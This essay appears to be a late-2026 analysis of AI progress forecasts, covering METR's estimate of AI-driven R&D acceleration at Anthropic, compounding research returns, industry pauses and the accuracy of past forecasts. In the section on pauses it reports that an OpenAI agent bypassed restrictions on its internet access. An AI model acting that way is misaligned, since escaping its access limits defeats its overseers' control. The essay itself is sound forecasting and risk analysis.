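Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on the work their staff give to AI. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in this work than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. The length of real tasks that models complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either predicts.

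Naam's comparison matters because it concerns the kind of work the forecasts are about. But it covers only a few months, and people may give a model harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the improvement. He also uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable details.

### Has AI already sped up its own development?

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace possible, and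 tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like acceleration.

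Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and evidence of rapid progress could have made the shares more attractive. METR reached its conclusions independently, but readers have to trust its judgment about evidence they can't see.

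Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and may have misjudged their own output. But even if they were right, the company as a whole could still have sped up only twofold. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed is then

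1 / [(1 − s) + s / 12]

This equals 2 when s is about 55%. The remaining 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish, or deciding which ones to run. If AI then did its 55% instantly, the overall speedup would rise only to 2.2. Further gains would have to come from the work AI isn't yet doing.

METR heard that Anthropic's progress in October still came mainly from researchers who used AI as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

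Zvi Mowshowitz draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, here means AI developing its own successors without human help.) He argues that a doubled pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that an extrapolation he calls naive puts full RSI less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

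Naam and Mowshowitz examined different companies and used different measures, so their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. A company can improve its benchmark scores twice as fast while its models remain poor at messy, month-long projects. METR's finding is good evidence that AI can speed up a research team, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to work without one. Halving the four-month doubling time because Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled would count some of the acceleration twice, since that doubling time is already based partly on recent models.

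### Do improvements made by AI compound?

If AI helps build better AI, the better AI can help even more. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists often describe this with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next few take the times shown below.

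| r | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | Under 3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

If r is 2, progress becomes explosive, while if r is 0.5, AI still improves itself, though each improvement takes longer than the last. Nobody knows the value of r for AI research. It can't be inferred from one year of faster progress at Anthropic, because human researchers were doing much of the work and computing power was also growing.

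The model also leaves out the need to test ideas. If a thousand AI researchers each wanted to test one idea at the scale of Khatri and colleagues' longest run, they would need 100 million GPU-hours, which would occupy 100,000 chips for about six weeks. Adding researchers would only lengthen the wait for chips. Good researchers can partly get around this by choosing better ideas or learning more from small experiments, although small experiments can give misleading results.

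METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and said its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so other researchers can't check whether the company had got past a bottleneck or hadn't reached it yet.

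### Could pauses delay these dates?

Companies can also choose to slow development. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its RL training, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, did not.

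Two weeks hardly matter to a forecast that is uncertain by years. The September pause could have mattered more, but AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the pause doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI for long. Staff can also use a pause in training to improve algorithms on small models, so the next large run may start from a better method and recover part of the delay. A year-long pause at every leading company would have a much greater effect, but researchers can't predict from past trends whether governments and companies will agree to one.

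### How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Osborne told the MPs that Hinton had predicted in 2016 that all radiologists would be out of a job within six years, and that seven years later they weren't. Hinton actually said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists to talk to patients and colleagues, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the result.

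Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for a set of difficult maths problems called MATH. The forecasters expected AI to solve about 13% of them by June 2022, and it solved 50%. In 2022 FRI asked whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, and two companies' systems did it in July 2025. AISI also underestimated progress when it expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. FRI's forecasters may be too cautious about AGI as well, although AGI covers much more than maths.

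The results of large surveys can also change quickly. When AI Impacts asked in 2022 when machines would outdo people at every task, the median answer was 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047.

People who follow AI research closely may also have underestimated how much AI speeds it up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speedup of only 15 to 30% in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 100%, but its range goes as low as 30%, so Greenblatt's forecast could still turn out to be close.

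OpenAI's research intern is a success if we accept the company's own assessment. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That is about what one might expect of an intern, but it is a poor sign for a system that is supposed to work unaided 18 months later. *AI 2027* is harder to judge, because progress at Anthropic seems faster than forecast, while the length of real tasks at OpenAI seems to be behind the forecast.

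These cases suggest that AI tends to pass tests sooner than forecasters expect, but to replace the people who do the job later than they expect. Designing an RL algorithm that beats the others on a fixed set of tasks is much like passing a test, so I wouldn't be surprised if AI did that routinely by 2028. Running a research programme without people is more like doing a job, and AI could easily take several years longer to manage that than OpenAI plans.
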